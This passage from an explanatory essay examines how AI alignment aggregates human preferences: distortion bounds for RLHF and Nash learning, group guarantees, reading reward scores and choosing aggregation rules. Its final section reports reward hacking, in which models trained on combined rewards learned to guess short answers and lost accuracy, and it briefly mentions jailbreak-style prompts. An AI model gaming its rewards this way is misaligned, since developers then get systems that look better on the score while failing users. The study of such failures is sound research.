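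The proof uses a population in which both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. For example, suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones in the comparison data. The special answer has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for any other, but the data can't be used to identify it. With many answers to choose from, a method will almost certainly miss it and deliver an average utility 2.34 times lower than it could have.

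Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It chooses a maximal lottery over answers from the mixes the developer permits. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without such restrictions, its distortion is at most F². In that case, for large β, its distortion can reach at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

Gölz and colleagues consider a β of 4.6 plausible if a user would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. At that β, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most about 2.34, which they call quite reasonable. By contrast, the Borda count can have infinite distortion in older models of voting, where people always vote for what they prefer. But Nash learning does not solve the 60/40 example at β = 50. With only two answers, it picks A just as RLHF does, because A wins 60% of the comparisons.

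### Staying close to the reference model

Developers don't let a chatbot simply give the answer with the highest reward every time. They penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Shirali and colleagues give the standard formula for the best trade-off, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward ÷ λ)

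where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and A wins 60% of the comparisons, A's reward is higher by about 0.39. With λ = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, the same share as in the comparisons. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore turn a modest majority into near-unanimity.

Staying close to the reference model can also make RLHF's distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues proved that it can grow exponentially with β, because the answers people compare may differ from those the model can give. Here is a version of their construction with β = 10 and three answers, P, Q and R:

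| | Utility for 999 in 1,000 users | Utility for 1 in 1,000 users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |

Suppose R appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as P or Q. Q beats R in 0.10% of comparisons, mostly because of the one user in 1,000, while P beats R in only 0.06%. Since P and Q face R almost every time, Q gets a higher reward than P, although users choose P over Q 73% of the time. This matters when the chatbot can't give R, which has the highest reward. Suppose the reference model gives P and Q equally often and R practically never. Training then can't make the chatbot give R, so it shifts the chatbot towards Q. Users get an average benefit of 0.001 when P would have given them 0.1, a distortion of about 100.

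Nash learning compares answer P only with other answers the chatbot could give, so it picks P. Its guarantee of F holds for every reference model and every limit on how far the new model may move from that model. RLHF's distortion can even be unlimited if the developer chooses the two answers in a comparison together instead of drawing them independently.

A later paper that Haghtalab also co-wrote, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), is much more favorable to RLHF. It changes two assumptions: it limits how far the comparison data may differ from the reference model, and it clips the rewards, cutting off extreme values before the chatbot is trained. In a representative setting, the distortion then grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability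 under the reference model. In the example above, R is common in one and almost absent from the other, so B would be huge.

If both answers in each comparison come independently from the reference model, the distortion grows only in proportion to β. This is the best possible rate, though the constant may be worse than for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open, so the two papers don't contradict each other. A developer is much better off collecting comparisons between answers from the model it is about to train than reusing comparisons of other models' answers.

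The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the resulting model in this case as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. This overstates the model's usefulness when β is large. Matching the data to the reference model gives the 40% in the first example no way to show how much they prefer B.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

The average benefit can be high even when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) aims for every group to get close to what would be best for that group. Chatbots often have information about their users from settings or past conversations, so they can give different people different answers. In the 60/40 example, a chatbot that could identify each user's camp could give the majority A and the minority B, and the average utility would be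 0.76, higher than if everyone got the same answer.

If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each. But one person can be over 45, a woman and a parent, and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group quickly becomes impractical, since 20 groups can form more than a million combinations.

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, keeps one mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison a user makes, the algorithm updates every group that includes them. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most F, measured against the best single mix for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If the members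 of a group share a favourite answer that the chatbot is allowed to give, that group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee can't be better than F.

The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people who had each rated the same four coffees from 1 to 5. The algorithm received only one simulated choice per person, based on that person's ratings, and not the ratings themselves. The researchers measured how well it had done using the ratings of people left out of the training. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

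| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| A random coffee for everyone | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

The methods that learned a single mix for everyone did better than a randomly chosen coffee on average, but worse for the worst-served group. They moved towards coffees that most people liked but several groups liked less. GLHF with six groups also did slightly better than the others for the whole population. In a second test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with GLHF and 1.36 with Nash learning.

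Part of GLHF's advantage comes from the fact that it can serve different coffees to different people, as with the separate agreements in the Dutch energy consultation. Brodkey and colleagues did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. They also chose the groups by hand after exploring the data, partly because those groups' preferences differed from the average, so the advantage may be smaller for other groups. The distortion figures are based on the assumptions that each step on the 1-to-5 rating scale is worth the same to everyone and that the lowest rating is worth nothing.

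The main coffee test also falls outside the theory. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, where F is also infinite and provides no guarantee. But GLHF kept its advantage when choices were noisier. At β = 4, its worst-group distortion was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning.

A guarantee for every group may not hold for the whole population. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of user, who all value one answer at 1 and another at 0. One group contains the first two kinds and another contains the last two. If the chatbot gives the good answer only to the second kind, which belongs to both groups, each group gets half of the value it could have, but the population gets only a third. Developers can avoid this by making the whole population one of the groups, as Brodkey and colleagues did. People whose needs don't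 match any listed group still have no guarantee of their own.

### Reading a reward score

A difference in reward is best read as a prediction of what users will choose. With two answers, a difference of 0.39 means that a random user from the same population would pick the higher-scoring one about 60% of the time. With more answers, the prediction is approximate and depends on which answers people compared. In the two-answer example, the other 40% of users might be nearly indifferent or might lose something important, and the score would be the same in either case.

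The same caution applies to chatbot leaderboards that fit a single Bradley–Terry model to many people's votes. Gölz and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the top model on such a leaderboard could have an average utility about 1/β of another model's. The ranking also depends on which models compete with each other, so they are concerned that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

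Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. From these ranges they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. They tried this on a public dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for both together, although nothing in the model's input indicated that there were two standards.

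The conflict between the two standards affected how reward models scored harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. The best version of the researchers' method reduced the figure to 13% when they scored each answer by the low end of its range, and it was only two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness.

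A low r² is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that people disagree, because the method also counts careless or inconsistent answers as hidden context. To tell the difference, a developer has to know which choices came from the same person, or ask people how much the answers matter to them.

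## Where a single score misleads

Suppose a developer has solved the measurement problems, so that every score is accurate and comparable between people and between values. The developer still has to choose an aggregation rule. The choice would hardly matter if nearly all rules picked the same system, but in this invented example it decides the result:

| | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
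| Safety for group 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Privacy for group 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Safety for group 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Privacy for group 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A |
| Mean of all four scores | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Minimum of all four scores | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Geometric mean of all four scores | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |
| Lowest value for each group, then mean over groups | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Mean over groups for each value, then lowest value | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

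System A gives each group a lot of one value and almost none of the other, while system B is mediocre on both values for every group. A ranks above B if high scores can make up for low ones.

### The order of aggregation

The last two rows both take a mean over groups and a minimum over values, but in opposite orders. Averaging over groups first gives system A 0.5 on safety and 0.5 on privacy, although neither group experiences either level. As in the triage example, the order matters because the two steps use different rules.

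Averaging over groups first also hides which groups score low on which values. If system C scores 0.9 on both values for group 1 and 0.1 on both for group 2, its averages are again 0.5 and 0.5, so any method that starts with these averages must give A and C the same score. A method that starts with each group can give them different scores, though someone still has to decide which system is worse.

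Economists who measure poverty have the same problem, because a person can lack income, health and education at once. They can start by combining the attributes for each person, or by combining each attribute across people. In *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003) showed that the two orders are guaranteed to agree only under extremely stringent conditions. They consider it sound to start with individuals, but researchers often have only a total for each attribute. In *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2012) went further and argued that all methods that start with the attributes are seriously flawed. A developer who surveys one sample about safety and another about privacy has to use such a method.

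Scoring each group separately can still hide poor results if each group's score is an average. *APPA* (2026), which trains language models on the preferences of several groups, reports the average group score and the lowest one, but each group's score is an average over all test questions. A group that scored 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half would get 0.5, so the lowest group score would not reveal the 0.1s.

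### How a single score can fail

When scores are averaged, small gains on many values can offset a grave breach of one. Suppose a hospital chatbot scores 0.8 on each of ten values. After an update it gives patients' records to anyone who asks, so privacy falls to 0, but the other nine scores rise to 0.9. The mean rises from 0.80 to 0.81. One remedy is to limit the harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives training methods that maximise total welfare while keeping the harm to any person or group within a bound, and tests them on people's real preferences about matters such as kidney allocation. Gains elsewhere then can't offset harm beyond the bound, though someone has to decide where to set the bound.

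When a score weights groups by population, small gains for a majority can outweigh large losses for a minority. If all users start at 0.8, and 95% gain 0.04 while the other 5% fall to 0.2, the average rises to 0.808. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback a developer should collect on a limited budget, and proves that maximising the mean can neglect a group almost entirely. For any level above 0, however low, there is a case with two groups in which the budget could meet both groups' needs, but every allocation that maximises the mean leaves one group at that level. Suitable weights can correct this if the developer knows what each group needs.

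An average score can also hide growing inequality between groups, even when no group does worse. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment that tuned language models to answer like particular social groups. After tuning, the models' answers fit every group better, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on all five characteristics tested, including income and marital status.

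A score can change because the sample of stakeholders has changed, even if the systems have not. In the table, averaging over groups first puts system A ahead when the groups are equally large. If group 1 makes up more than 62.5% of the respondents, A's average for privacy drops below 0.4 and system B scores higher. Group 1 may exceed that share simply because its members answered more emails.

A ranking based on a very large sample can still be fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the most influential votes, so losing two random votes would rarely have this effect. But the result shows that the top model's lead was too small to mean much. Rankings on MT-bench, which uses expert judges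 and carefully written questions, were notably more robust.

A ranking based on a single score can also hide missing data. *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling the values of language models, could calculate a combined score for only 17 model configurations. The paper does not publish the ranking as "value alignment", partly because it would hide 18 configurations that were not fully measured.

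Finally, systems with opposite profiles can get equal scores. If system A instead gave privacy to group 1 and safety to group 2, its score would stay the same under all five rules in the table, even if group 1 urgently needed safety. Kierans and colleagues' measure gives 0.002 both when an AI opposes all 999 people and when one person disagrees with the AI and the other 998 people.

Real comparisons show the same pattern in a milder form. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of language models with similar overall accuracy in English. The median gap between them is 1.24 percentage points overall but 4.70 points on separate subjects. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom on positive effects overall but was the best at supporting creativity.

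### How often the sum and the product disagree

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) measures how often the choice of rule changes the result. It compares the sum of the groups' gains with the Nash product, which multiplies the gains together. A group's gain is how much better off it is than it would be without an agreement. Suppose one proposal shortens the wait for an appointment by 101 days for two groups and by 1 day for a third, and another shortens it by 51 days for all three. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

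The study applied both rules to three existing datasets and to randomly generated scenarios:

| Data | Disagreements | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (AI-generated values for and against an action) | 1,521 | 98,694 | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality (how acceptable different groups find a statement) | 3 | 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine (whom a self-driving car should save, by country) | 89 | 12,600 | 0.7% |
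| Random scenarios with gains from 1 to 101 | 172,144 | 999,901 | 17% |

These figures are rough because they depend heavily on the scale of the scores. In the study's example from Value Kaleidoscope, all scores lie between 1 and 2. When no score can be more than twice another, the sum and the product usually produce the same ranking. The random scenarios allow much larger ratios, which helps to explain why the rules disagree more than ten times as often there. The low rates for the real datasets therefore don't show that the rules would rarely disagree about a hospital policy that helps one group a hundred times as much as another.

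The study also asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three proposals, in cases where the two rules disagreed. Without charts, 54% of the answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum, while the rest went to the third proposal. A chart that displayed each proposal's sum as an area should have favored the sum, but with it 76% of the answers matched the product and 12% matched the sum. People also preferred the proposal selected by the product rule to the one selected by the minimum rule.

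This is good evidence against the plain sum, but weaker evidence for multiplication. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of the answers without charts matched it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Many participants apparently found the numbers hard to judge, and with the area chart the figure rose to 73%. The study also tested sums with a penalty for inequality. At two moderate penalty settings, these sums gave the same result as the product in every scenario, so the answers can't show whether people prefer these sums or the product.

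### Whether the rare cases matter most

When the sum and the product rank two options differently, the one with the higher sum is always more unequal, if equality is measured as the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. This ratio is 0.6 for system A and 1 for system B. The rules therefore disagree when a higher total comes with a more uneven distribution, which is where the choice between them ought to matter.

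But some of these cases are close calls. In an example from Value Kaleidoscope, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, to help the couple make up. Values such as friendship and compassion support this, while honesty and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived oppose it. The sum is 14.8 to 14.6 against sending the flowers, and the product is 25.0 to 23.3 in favour. (These totals take compassion's support as 1.9, since the 1.0 printed in the table doesn't fit the other scores in its row.) Either answer seems defensible, and the choice between them matters little.

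The study counts disagreements but doesn't measure how much people would lose from the wrong choice, so it can't show whether the disagreements fall on the most important cases. A rate of 1.5% would still affect about 15,000 decisions a day in a system that makes a million. The rate can also rise when a developer designs new options to score well under one rule. In the simulated tax system, for example, searching with the product led to different norms than searching with the minimum.

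### Optimising against the score

Developers often train AI systems to raise a combined score, and training can find ways to do so that nobody wanted. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. They tried several ways of combining the rewards:

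| Reward | Problems solved in four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With equal weights, the model learned to guess, because a guess always earns the reward for brevity, while a careful solution earns the reward for correctness only some of the time. Using a simplified model of this kind of training, Li and colleagues proved that it ends up favouring the easier reward under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone. This happens even if both rewards measure something useful.

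A small weight on brevity did not prevent this. In training, each answer's score is compared with the average for the same problem, and the difference is divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all wrong, and four of them are short. With a weight of 0.5 on brevity, the short answers get 0.5 and the long ones 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.25, and each short answer is one standard deviation above average. With a weight of 0.1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the weight cancels out and each short answer is still one standard deviation above average.

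The minimum gives no credit for brevity alone, but it failed too, because a long correct solution earns nothing while a short guess is sometimes right. This was partly a failure of training, since the model in the last row of the table gave more answers that were both correct and short, and so had a higher average minimum than the model trained on the minimum.

The last rule gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. With this rule, the model solved nearly as many problems as it did when scored on correctness alone, and used 44% fewer tokens. The rule works because correctness clearly comes first in mathematics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single main objective, so it would not help a hospital that cares about both safety and privacy but can't put either first.

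Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. They also tried changing the weights during training to put more pressure on whichever reward was lagging. On three mathematics tests, the same base model got these results:

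| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at mathematics but gave it the highest mean score. Anyone who chose by that score would pick the least accurate of the three models.

A single score can also mislead when some of the rewards in it vary more than others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that training tends to ignore rewards that vary little between answers. In a translation task, training improved readability but neglected consistency with the original. The paper proposes rescaling the rewards so that they all vary equally. When Li and colleagues tried this with correctness and brevity, the model solved only 21.7% of the problems, because rescaling doesn't make a correct answer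 as easy to produce as a short one.

These experiments involve simple rewards for mathematics, not human values. But a chatbot developer who rewards both honesty and politeness could have the same problem if politeness is easier to produce.

### When one number is enough

One number is enough to choose a system if that system is better on every score. If system A's two scores of 0.1 rose to 0.5, A would beat B under all five rules in the table. The weights would affect the size of A's lead but not which system is chosen.

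A single number is also adequate if the verdict is the same under every plausible combination of weights and aggregation rules. Checking this requires varying both. System A's mean is 0.5 whatever the weights of safety and privacy, as long as the two groups count equally, so a developer who varied only those weights would think its lead was secure. But System A would fall behind if the developer used the minimum or the geometric mean instead.

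Some rankings barely change when the scores are combined differently. *ATLAS* (2026) compares how well 26 language models handle long texts, and by default combines three category scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores. Using the arithmetic or geometric mean instead gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995 (1 means identical), and no model moved more than three places. Ranking models by their lowest category score alone gave a correlation of at least 0.945. The rankings are similar partly because models that are good at one of these tasks tend to be good at most of the others.

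The averaging rule can still make a large difference for a single model with uneven scores. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* incorrectly gives 50.6). Conflicting values, such as safety and privacy in the triage example, are more likely than related skills to produce uneven scores like these.

Scores about values can also be robust. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tests how accurately language models reproduce survey answers from different countries. Its main conclusions hold when questions rather than topics are weighted equally, and when any one of the 11 topics is left out. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by contrast, changing the mix of benchmarks reversed the order of two models on positive effects, so that comparison can't reasonably be reported as one number. The comparison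 on negative effects can, because one model's advantage remained when any single benchmark was removed.

A developer can also use a mean score to track one system over time, as long as the weights, the scales and the groups surveyed stay the same. If the mean falls, at least one of the scores it averages must have fallen, so the developer knows to look at the full profile. A rise is less informative because the mean can rise while some scores fall, as it would have for the chatbot that gave away patients' records. The mean stops being a useful warning once the developer trains the system to raise it.
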